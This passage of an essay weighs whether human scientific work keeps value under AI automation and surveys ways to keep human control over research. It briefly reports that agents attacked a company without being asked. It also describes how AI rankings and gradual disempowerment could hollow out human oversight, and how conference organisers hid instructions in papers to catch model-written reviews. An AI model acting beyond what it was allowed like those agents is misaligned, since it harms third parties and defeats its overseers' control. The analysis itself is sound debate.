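Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, has felt the loss that Togelius fears and has tried to work out whether it would really be a loss. *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* compares scientists to polar explorers. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, saw Amundsen's flag and was devastated to have come "without the reward of priority". Nobody can now be the first to reach the Pole, and nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that a machine has already proved. If discovery is valuable in itself and machines make all the remaining discoveries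 first, humanity permanently loses something of value.

The argument assumes that machines would get through good questions faster than new ones appear. By Hogg's rough estimate, a language model that finishes a project in minutes, where a human team takes months, is about 100,000 times faster, and astronomers in the United States might have enough computers to run 10,000 copies. Their combined output would be a billion times that of one person. Hogg doubts that a billion good ideas arise each year, so the machines might run short of them. The machines would still do nearly all the research, and people would be left with questions that no machine had taken up.

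Lederman nevertheless came to reject the argument. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved thousands of people, perhaps millions. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse. Lederman concludes that a discovery's value lies in what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding, or the lives saved.

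This example shows that being first in the history of the universe doesn't matter. But Fleming didn't know about the alien, so he still had to make the discovery himself. If he had found the alien's notes and copied out the recipe, he would have saved just as many people, but most of us would admire him less as a scientist. Strong automation is more like copying the notes, because anyone could read the machine's answer. So Lederman may be right about priority and still have missed some of the value of finding things out for oneself.

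Human scientists also use up discoveries that others could have made, as Thurston did with foliations. Few people would say that he should have worked more slowly to leave some theorems for others. The scarcity of discoveries doesn't justify holding back a faster researcher unless it matters greatly that the researcher is a machine. One possible difference is that after Thurston, people could still hope to be first in some other field.

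### What counts as an achievement

A woman who takes a helicopter to the top of a mountain ends up in the same place as one who climbs it, but only the climber has achieved anything. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford says that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes a product. The climber has to know what she is doing, since reaching the top by luck wouldn't count. The product doesn't have to be useful, because Bradford thinks much of the value comes from exercising one's will and reason against the difficulty.

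If Bradford is right, strong automation would leave room for achievement in science. A mathematician who proved a theorem without looking at the machine's proof would have done something just as difficult as before. She would have less reason to try, though, and fewer people might pay her to do it.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm are more worried, arguing in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021) that machines at work can leave people contributing so little that they deserve hardly any credit for the result. They call this an *achievement gap*, the counterpart of the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person clearly deserves the blame. On their account, how much someone has achieved depends partly on the value of the output, how much she contributed and how much effort she chose to put in. A mathematician who proved a known theorem again would rate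 highly for effort but poorly for the value of the output.

In the opposite case, an Anthropic staff member asked a model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The output was remarkable, but the staff member contributed only the choice of a famous problem. Achievement gaps like this can appear long before scientists are redundant. A biologist who approves hypotheses, runs the assay that a system has chosen and signs the paper still does work the result depends on, so Togelius would call this weak automation. Yet she may feel, perhaps rightly, that the discovery isn't really hers. If achievement is what makes science worth doing, Togelius's line between tools and replacements comes too late, as it does for anyone worried about skill.

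### Knowing an answer and understanding it

Understanding is the good most likely to survive. Philosophers distinguish it from knowing that something is true. In *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* (2010), Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. A father tells his young son the cause. The son now knows why the house burned down, since a reliable person told him, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

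*Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (Alison Hills, 2009) describes what the son lacks. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case that nobody has explained to her. Hills was writing about morality, but the list fits science well. A student who accepts on authority that heavier stars burn out sooner can pass the fact on, but one who understands why can also work out what should happen to a star of some other mass.

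People can sometimes gain understanding from what others tell them, as Kenneth Boyd argues in *Testifying Understanding* (2017). An explanation works best when the listener already knows enough to use it, and the boy in Pritchard's example doesn't.

If an oracle could answer every scientific question correctly and explain each answer as fully as anyone wanted, what would people still be missing? *Automating science* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at a French biophysics institute, describes something close to such an oracle, a network of computers and robots that runs its own experiments and sometimes tells people to come back in a month. The post raises the problem of who could vouch for the machine once the last human scientists had gone, and why anyone's grandchildren should trust it. That problem is serious in practice, but the question here assumes it has been solved.

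People with an oracle would not automatically understand its answers. Ergosphere points out that students who read the solutions to a problem set and nod along often fail the exam. But the oracle could also set exercises, find students' mistakes and give hints. People willing to work could then understand far more than any scientist does today.

Other people discovered nearly everything a scientist understands. A physicist who works through general relativity has no worse an understanding of it because Einstein got there first, in 1915. If the oracle's world still seems poorer than ours, the loss must lie in discovery or contribution, or in people no longer bothering to learn. Lederman thinks it plausible that understanding mathematics, or the nature of our existence, is good in its own right even if "someone or something has gotten there first". He takes little comfort from this, because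 he was trained to produce knowledge and not merely to acquire it.

People might also be unable to understand the oracle's explanations. Lederman shares Douglas Hofstadter's fear that a superintelligence could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. A full explanation is no use to someone who can't grasp its concepts, and exercises may not help. If so, strong automation would leave people unable to understand much of what is known, and pausing research would not help them catch up.

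Perhaps machines could do the understanding instead. Krenn and Champion want to turn aims such as understanding and curiosity into objectives that a computer can pursue and that don't refer to people. If this works, machines might understand the universe better than anyone ever has, even if no person understands it. Someone who thinks understanding is good wherever it occurs should be pleased. Hogg might also be partly pleased, since he says deep-ocean octopuses or truly intelligent machines that did astrophysics with us would probably have to count as ends too.

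### Science as a game

One of the NeurIPS panelists compared future scientists to chess players, suggesting that a pastime can be worth pursuing even when machines are much better at it. The best-known defence of this idea is *The Grasshopper* (1978), by the philosopher Bernard Suits. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could easily carry the ball to the hole, but she chooses to use a club because otherwise she wouldn't be playing golf.

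Suits imagined a utopia where machines meet every need, and argued that games would be all that was left for people to do. One of its inhabitants wants to be a scientist. The computers already hold all the answers, so he has to avoid looking them up, which makes his science a game as well. A person with access to the oracle could keep doing research in the same way, by not asking it for the answers.

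Nick Bostrom took the thought further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do in a "solved world" where technology can do everything better than they can. The problem goes beyond jobs. Lederman picks out the claim that loving parents might even leave raising their children to a robot, because it would never lose its temper. Studying could also become pointless if technology could put knowledge straight into someone's brain. Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good. It could be full of pleasure and rich experience, and people could create artificial purposes by choosing goals they have to reach by their own efforts. Some goals also depend on who does the work. A child's drawing pleases a grandparent more than a better one by a stranger, and people might likewise want a proof *by a human*, which no machine could supply.

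Lederman agrees that such projects could give people a sense of purpose. Chess is more popular than ever, even though Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, and people kept doing the high jump after they learned to fly. He suggests we might come to value "the sport of understanding with our own brains". A commenter on his essay objected that we watch a high jumper to see a human jump, but want the finished product from intellectual work. Lederman replied that this was his point, because people could change what they value about intellectual work.

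Togelius loves games but still turned the panelist down, because he doesn't find playing them as meaningful as adding to human knowledge. The distinction is reasonable, because checkmate has no value outside chess, and a program that is better at reaching it takes nothing from the players except the title of best in the world. A cancer researcher, by contrast, is trying to help patients. Once a machine has solved her problem, she can still work on it for its own sake, but solving it will no longer help them.

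William Shanks is perhaps a closer comparison than a chess player. In the nineteenth century he spent years calculating by hand a table of the reciprocals of the primes up to 110,000, because people could use it. By the 1940s a machine could have produced the table in a day. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but does not grieve for hand calculation, and it would be odd to revive hand calculation to give people like Shanks something to do.

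Suits himself raised a doubt near the end of *The Grasshopper*, where his characters consider that most people might not think life worth living unless they could believe they were doing something useful. Togelius later wrote similarly of jobs in general that most people want to matter and to feel that society in some way depends on them. Some science would also be impractical as a hobby. Amateurs could try to prove theorems on their own, but somebody would have to pay for a particle accelerator.

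### A patient asked to wait

Imagine a patient who will die within a year. Machines could find a treatment in time, but a rule requires people to do the research, which will take them three years. The doctor explains that the rule exists so that researchers can keep meaningful work, not for safety.

Probably nothing the doctor could add would make this acceptable to the patient. Hogg's appeal to Kant doesn't help, because the patient is an end in herself too. She could reasonably complain that the rule treats the researchers' fulfilment as more important than her life.

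Adding up the gains and losses doesn't favour the researchers either. In the invented programme with a two-year delay, keeping people involved leads to about 200,000 deaths. If each of those people would otherwise have lived another 30 years, the delay takes away 6 million years of life. If the delay preserves meaningful work for 1,000 scientists, each would have to gain something worth 6,000 years of life to make up for that loss.

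Defenders of human science can reply that the case is unrealistic. *Automating science* calls most arguments from faster cancer cures fallacious, on the grounds that they weigh speculative benefits against harms language models already cause, and that nobody has outlined a credible path to the cures. That may be a good reason not to expect a patient in this position soon, but we would still need to know what to say to her if there were one.

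A better reply is that societies already let people die for the sake of other goods. Governments fund telescopes and opera houses with money that could have gone to hospitals, and few people think this is always wrong. If that is sometimes acceptable, perhaps somewhat slower medical progress is also acceptable to keep science human. But a government that funds a telescope is dividing a limited budget, whereas the rule in the example would stop a patient from using a machine that is ready to save her. Some people see an important moral difference between the two, and others see none because patients die in both cases.

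The patient might answer differently if the doctor gave another reason for the delay. If human checks made the treatment more likely to work, she might agree to wait for her own sake, but the value of the checks would then be clinical. If the research were about the age of the universe, no patient would be waiting for it. The case against delay is overwhelming in core medical research, nearly absent in cosmology, and somewhere in between for most science.

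Togelius would say that the example leaves out the most important thing, which is that the loss of science could be permanent. He objects to getting a cure sooner "if that means we can never do science again". The patient's death is permanent too, but the loss of science could affect everyone born afterwards. This makes it a larger loss than the careers of 1,000 scientists, and harder to estimate, since we don't know how much people who had grown up without human science would miss it.

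### Humanity's inquiry as a shared good

If science is valuable only because scientists love it, a slower pace benefits a small group and leaves everyone else worse off. Lederman puts this objection more sharply when he writes that it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of other people's disease because it takes away your chance to be a hero. He is describing a temptation he feels himself.

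The natural reply is that science also belongs to people who don't do it. Peiris describes her work as part of a story that humanity has been telling about the universe and our place in it. Lederman calls his research a little backwater and doesn't follow all the details of the leading figures' work, but he understands enough to feel part of a joint effort. He expects to lose that feeling if machines take over. Someone who has never done an experiment may likewise be proud that *we* worked out how old the universe is.

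If the good is shared this widely, a small gain per person could balance the deaths. Dividing 6 million years of life among 8 billion people gives less than seven hours each, so it would be enough for everyone on Earth to gain as much from having people do the research as they would from seven extra hours of life.

Many philosophers would refuse to add things up this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and getting very painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we must free him at once, however large the audience, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what he suffers. By the same reasoning, no amount of shared pride could justify letting the patient die. Anyone who accepts the addition must accept it for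 the football match too, or explain why the cases differ.

It is also unclear how much of the shared good depends on people doing the work. Hogg's concession about the public's love of astronomy suggests that many people mainly want to hear about black holes and the beginning of the universe, whoever or whatever studied them. Neither he nor Peiris offers evidence about how the public would feel about discoveries made by machines. A survey could ask people whether such discoveries would mean less to them, though their answers might change once machines made every discovery.

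Togelius thinks his argument also applies to art, music and every other kind of creative and intellectual work. If strong automation reached all of these, a large part of humanity, not just scientists, would lose something they have now. That would make the loss more serious, but a rule for science alone would protect only a small part of what was at risk.

### Where arguments run out

Each side accuses the other of selfishness. Togelius calls it "incredibly egoistic" for AI researchers to enjoy inventing the methods that will leave the next generation with nothing to contribute. Vass thinks it is egotistical to believe that a researcher's personal journey matters more than knowledge. Either charge might be true of some people, but it wouldn't show which goods are worth more.

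Lederman tries to explain away his own intuition. He was brought up to see scientists as heroes and discoveries as the great prizes of life, and he suspects that his dread reflects this upbringing rather than a real loss of value. He draws a comparison with the dying dialects of the Italian valley where his in-laws live, which have words for every stage in the life of a chestnut. He thinks it is reasonable to mourn them, although the villagers are better off than when they depended on chestnuts for food, and hardly anyone wants to go back. He accepts that something good would be lost if work were no longer needed, but he expects love, friendship and art to more than make up for it.

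But upbringing can explain almost any value, including the belief that curing disease is better than respecting tradition. If that explanation discredits Lederman's love of discovery, it is not obvious why it wouldn't discredit other values too. That people would adapt to life without discovery doesn't prove much either. Lederman quotes Amodei's remark that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting, and we don't miss hunting. But a child who grew up without music might not miss it either, and we would still think she had lost something.

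People feel very differently about this. One commenter on Lederman's essay, who has been retired for more than four years, spends his time on films, video games and books, doesn't look for meaning in his life, and is happy. Another, a physicist, explores deep caves because they are among the last places on Earth that nobody has seen. If AI made him obsolete as a physicist, he would take up caving full-time, at least until robots could do it. A third thought a world without needed work would be a dystopia in every sense. They disagree about what makes a life go well, and more evidence about AI would not change that.

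Close colleagues who know the technology equally well can disagree. Garraffo says that what she loves is "to chase the truth". Her deputy, Rafael Martínez-Galarza, uses Claude in his own research. He told Sokol that he could turn much of what he discusses with students into a prompt and get the results faster, but he isn't sure he wants to. He thinks of science as something people do together, and would find it more rewarding to spend months on a problem with another person than minutes with the most brilliant chatbot. He doesn't see why anyone would rush to understand the universe "if that means a step back in the human experience".

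## How people could keep control of the direction and pace of research

People who disagree about whether doing science is valuable in itself might still agree that people should decide what science is for. Someone who does not want to work in a laboratory could reasonably object if machines spent public money on questions no citizen had chosen.

### Choosing questions without doing the research

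Governments need value judgments as well as facts to decide which questions to study. Suppose a reliable AI system estimates that research on malaria would save more lives than equally expensive research on a rare childhood disease. Officials would still have to decide how much priority to give children whom nobody else is trying to help, and how to compare either programme with a telescope. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose markets in which AI agents and human scientists would negotiate over research resources, though they accept that some outcomes can't be compared with each other or reduced to economic value.

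People can choose the direction and pace of research without doing any of it themselves. The US Congress greatly expanded cancer research in 1971, and since 1996 it has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Few of its members could have done the experiments they funded or refused to fund. A legislature could direct fully automated science in much the same way, so keeping this control would not protect scientists' jobs. It would also cause little delay, because machines could carry on with the old priorities while a committee debated new ones.

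In laboratory science, choosing a direction may matter more as AI improves. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing one stays high. AI can already predict millions of new crystal structures, far more than anyone can make and measure, so whoever chooses which ones to test largely decides the direction of the field.

### How control can become empty

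*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system rebels. Governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed workers and customers, so both have had a reason to care what people want. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to rely on it, and that reason weakens. People keep their votes but depend more and more on AI to learn what is happening and to carry out their decisions.

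Togelius makes a similar point about democracy, which he thinks works partly because people can threaten to bring society to a halt by refusing to work. Scientists have some of this power today, since they can refuse to build a weapon or tell a parliamentary committee that the minister is wrong. A government with fully automated research would not have to worry about either.

Suppose officials receive 10,000 research proposals from AI systems, another AI ranks them, and the officials pick from the top ten. The ranking has removed 99.9% of the options before they choose. If the ranking favours questions with plenty of data, the officials may never find out what they missed. To really direct research, they need advice from people who understand the field well enough to ask what is missing from the list.

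Ministers already rely on experts they can't follow, but those experts have different employers and political views, and they contradict each other in public. Competing AI systems might provide the same check if they didn't share blind spots. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but don't measure it, and nobody knows how many independent experts a government needs to stay in control. A few hundred might be enough, which would be a reason to keep training some scientists but not to slow research down.

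The worry has spread beyond academic papers. Mowshowitz reports in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #197*) that in late 2026 many people said they opposed handing the future over to AI, while many also saw strong forces pushing towards it.

### Slowing down for skill or for safety

A society might slow research to protect people's skills, or to protect people from what the research produces. Meeting one of these goals doesn't ensure the other. An AI system that did all of astronomy could be safe and still leave astronomers with no skills, and skilled programmers who wrote every line of code by hand could still build a dangerous AI system.

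The two reasons also call for different remedies. Better training can protect skill without delaying any discovery, but a safety delay works only if the dangerous system arrives later. The safety reason could disappear if researchers learned to make AI reliably safe, whereas people will probably always learn more slowly than machines can produce results.

The two reasons are most closely linked in AI research, because people who don't understand a system will find it hard to make it safe. People at the leading AI companies have also begun to publicly debate a slower pace of research.

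### The proposals to pace AI research

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including those of Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki. The signatories fear that once AI automates AI research, systems could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow down, though the signatories aren't yet asking anyone to do so.

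In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He wants AI companies to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments, and he wants democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian states. In 2023 he saw no good use for extra time, but he now thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from.

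In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, posted on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and testing, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

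The waiting period is one way for people to set the pace of research, because it gives them time to study a model before they use it to help build the next one. But a 14-day wait ends on schedule even if nobody understands the model by then.

The delays would also be short. Using a forecasting model, Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout, these delays would shrink to about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue in the meantime. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland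 generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even the standards Anthropic aspires to woefully inadequate. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

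Other critics distrust whoever would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the power regulators would have. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports his complaint that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling officials who could switch it off. He also thinks rules that only large companies can afford to follow would shut out new competitors. This is a familiar and serious problem with regulation, but it is more a reason to avoid badly designed rules than to have no rules.

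Neither Amodei nor the letter argues that science in general should move more slowly. Amodei opens his September essay by saying he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His case for pacing rests on the danger of the systems and doesn't depend on whether scientists care about doing research. The closest point to Togelius's concern comes from Edward Hughes, who signed the letter and commented that people need time to understand how AI is changing society.

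Slower AI progress would still delay strong automation in other sciences, but five months is too short to train even one doctoral student. Scientists could also keep using the models they already have, which Rodriguez thinks could transform science even if companies stopped building more powerful ones (*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, 2026).

### Let them cook, or ban and punish

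For science outside AI, Hogg describes two extreme policies and rejects both. Under one, *let-them-cook*, astronomers would encourage the use of language models to choose projects, carry them out and submit the papers, while people mostly read and discussed the results. This would cause no delay and would probably produce the most knowledge. Hogg's main objection is that nobody would become an astrophysicist any more. He also doubts that people could keep checking the work at that rate. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, which makes their work hard to repeat. And if machines wrote and read nearly every paper, there would be no reason for the papers to be in a human language, so astronomers would need another model to translate them.

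Under *ban-and-punish*, scientists could use language models only for menial tasks and would be penalized for breaking the rule. This would protect human participation in research, and astronomy would go on much as it did in 2019. But Hogg thinks a ban would violate academic freedom and stop young scientists from using better methods. He also expects enforcement to be impossible or to take up a large share of astronomers' time, because machine-written work keeps getting harder to detect. A similar ban in medicine would do far more harm, since patients would lose any advances the tools had sped up.

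Enforcement could also harm people who have done nothing wrong. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which seven programs meant to detect AI writing wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Scientists who are not native speakers also seem to gain the most from AI's help with writing.

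A narrow ban can sometimes work. For its 2026 conference, ICML, a large machine-learning meeting, had some reviewers agree not to use language models. The organisers hid instructions in the papers for models to include certain phrases in their reviews, and rejected nearly 500 papers by authors whose own reviewing broke the agreement. But this only caught people who gave the file to a model and didn't notice the phrases. The method also requires control of the file, so nobody could use it to catch an astronomer who analyses her own data with a model.

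Hogg believes there must be a middle way but isn't sure he can find it. He reports a colleague's suggestion that scientists should ask a language model only for the kind of help they would ask of someone who isn't a co-author. Such a person might help speed up code but wouldn't write the paper. Another suggestion is that nobody should ask people to read something that took much less time to write than to read. This would set a human pace by making writers spend about as long on a text as their readers do. It would also exclude some of the best machine results, such as OpenAI's 199-page manuscript on the zeta function, if that took close to the average of three hours of computing.

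### Authors who can explain their results

Most existing rules hold a person responsible for the work and leave the choice of method fairly open. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, says AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. For its 2026 meeting, the ICLR conference told authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for any false statements that resulted. But people can take responsibility for a proof they don't understand, so these rules alone don't ensure that people understand the work.

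Ntampaka and colleagues, who are mostly astronomers, describe a stricter standard, under which authors should understand how a result came about, be able to explain and defend it, and judge whether it is correct. One research group among them, the Chesapeake ML-Astro Research Group, adopted a similar policy in early 2025. Its members may use AI output only if they can say that they would stake their professional reputation on it and have the expertise to evaluate it critically. They also may not use AI in ways that create work for their colleagues.

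Under this rule, research has to wait while authors catch up with the machine. Schwartz needed about two weeks to turn Claude's three-day draft into a paper he could defend. The Anthropic staff member who asked for work on the Riemann hypothesis would have needed either years of training or a mathematician as co-author. For most of its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI would have had to find specialists willing to learn arguments they had no part in making.

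Journals can't rely on authors to say whether they understand their own papers, because people who use AI often overestimate what they have learned. A conference could interview some authors instead, as universities do with doctoral students. If it accepted 5,000 papers and picked 250 at random for an hour-long interview with two experts, the experts would spend 500 hours in total. That would add little to the work of reviewing, and every author would have to prepare because any paper could be picked. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves the research.

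The rule should not keep a useful result, such as a possible treatment, from people who need it. A journal could publish a result that nobody yet understands and clearly label it as unexplained, which would preserve the incentive to explain it.

### Practice without AI

People lose some research skills if they don't practise them, so a laboratory might set aside time for work without AI. Ntampaka and colleagues describe an imaginary "Craftsmanship" laboratory, whose main purpose is to train scientists. Students there generally try a task before they consult AI, and use it mostly as a tutor, though they may use it more freely as they gain experience. A "High Leverage" laboratory instead gives up some training for speed. Ntampaka and colleagues think both can be legitimate, but they disagree among themselves about where to draw the line.

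Aviation has tried something similar. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in training and when the workload on ordinary flights was low. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency could not determine how often they did so. Aviation's experience shows that an industry can recognise the problem and propose a sensible remedy, but it is not good evidence that the remedy worked. A research group that adopts such a policy would need to test its students without AI, especially since a quarter of the participants in one trial used AI despite explicit warnings.

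Giving students protected time to practise research need not delay urgent results. A laboratory can have AI analyse a cancer dataset today while a student spends six months learning to analyse it herself. But Hogg thinks students also need to find out something new, which they can't do if a machine has already finished the project. Supervisors would have to set some questions aside for them, and the answers might come a year or two later. That delay does almost no harm in cosmology, but in medicine supervisors would need to choose questions that no patient is waiting on.

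A laboratory has to pay for its students' time. A supervisor who trains students properly may publish less than one who doesn't, even though other laboratories will later employ those students. Funders could correct this by paying for training separately and judging it by what former students can do.

### Keeping the agenda in human hands

A funder that wants to set the agenda itself could reserve part of its budget for questions that people propose without an AI ranking. It could also ask experts to read a random sample of the proposals that the ranking rejected. Both would take time and money, but neither would delay the rest of the research. If the experts kept finding excellent proposals among the rejects, the funder would know that the ranking was influencing its agenda.

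The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research, already limits the role of AI in grant applications. Since September 2025 it has refused to consider applications that AI substantially developed, and it accepts no more than six a year from each lead researcher. It introduced the cap after some researchers submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. The cap protects reviewers' time and will affect few people, because hardly anyone submitted more than six a year before. The ban on AI-developed applications is harder to enforce and could exclude a good idea because it was generated by AI.

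### Releasing results at a rate people can absorb

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families, all at once. Releasing one family a day would have taken just over a year and given mathematicians a better chance of reading each one properly. A slower release helps people understand the results, and in pure mathematics the delay will rarely harm anyone.

However, people would waste that year if they worked on problems OpenAI had already solved but not published. The company could avoid this by announcing which problems it had solved, but then most mathematicians would stop working on them, and slow release would no longer protect discovery by people. It would also delay research that builds on the results. It would probably be better to publish everything and let journals or groups of specialists decide what to study first.

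Machines can also make results easier to absorb. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (November 2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, reading the first version would take about 24 years of full-time work, and the second about five weeks. People wouldn't normally study a formal proof line by line, and a shorter one isn't always clearer. But if the report is right, rewriting the proof helped prospective readers more than a delay of several years could have.

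Safety can be a good reason to delay publishing a result. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, eight technology companies joined the US government in early December in urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption, after advances in cryptography whose details were still unclear. If a result lets people break widely used codes, its discoverers should wait to publish it until everyone else has had time to replace those codes. The delay would protect bank accounts and medical records, even if every expert already understood the result.

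### Different rules for different fields

A university or funder could restrict AI more in fields where nobody is waiting for the results. In cosmology, it might require people to choose the questions and do a substantial part of the work. In medicine, it would require human checks only where they made a treatment safer or more likely to succeed. The hypothetical ten-year programme loses almost two years if people must do all the judging, so that rule would have to help patients enough to justify the lost time.

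Regulators already treat research differently according to the harm it might do. A drug trial needs approval from an ethics committee, while an analysis of old telescope data does not. These rules would instead sort projects by the harm of doing them late, which is much harder to predict. CRISPR, for example, would have been wrongly put in the slower category at first, because its medical use was not yet clear. A funder could let scientists apply to move a project into the faster category once its medical use became clear, but that wouldn't recover the time already lost.

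The rules would also change what scientists say about their work. Many now have a reason to exaggerate its medical value, because that helps them win grants. If labeling a project medical meant that machines could take it over, scientists who wanted to keep doing the work themselves would have a reason to understate its medical value. The funder would have to judge that value itself, ideally with advice from patients as well as scientists.

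### "It is coming anyway"

Some people at NeurIPS told Togelius that arguing was pointless because automated science is a train that people can either board or stand in front of. He called this "a remarkably cowardly argument". He thinks it is a truck, and that people had better steer it. He would require human decision-makers in some roles, and suggests they might also need licences to ensure they understand the processes they oversee.

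The spread of a technology depends partly on people's choices. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and research resumed under safety guidelines after a conference the following year. But they stopped for safety, for a short time, in a small field. It is much harder to think of a case where scientists gave up a faster method so they could keep doing the work themselves.

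Competition makes it hard to slow down, even for people who want to. A doctoral student who avoids AI may publish one paper while another student publishes three, and a hiring committee will probably notice the number of papers first. AI companies have the same problem. OpenAI's safety framework, Rodriguez notes, allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its next one. A rule that binds everyone would put each of them at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

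States compete too, but they may have more room to slow down than they think. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the American companies. Chinese developers learn from American models and published techniques, so they would have less to copy if new American models arrived later. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This supports a short American slowdown, but not one lasting the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires.

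In August 2025, Togelius proposed weakening the race between companies by making them publish every sufficiently expensive model immediately. They would then have little commercial reason to build a better one first. One objection is that everyone would also get the dangerous models. Togelius replied that these models contain no new knowledge, but that has become harder to believe since models began proving new theorems.

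Competition in science as a whole works differently, because a country that holds back can still use discoveries made elsewhere. If Denmark kept its cancer research at a human pace while other countries automated theirs, Danish patients could still receive the new treatments, and Denmark would mainly lose prestige and some of its industry. But Danish cancer researchers would then be working on problems that machines abroad had already solved, which is the science as a hobby that Togelius turned down. Human contributions would stay necessary only if nearly every country with advanced AI held back, and patients everywhere would then wait longer for new treatments.
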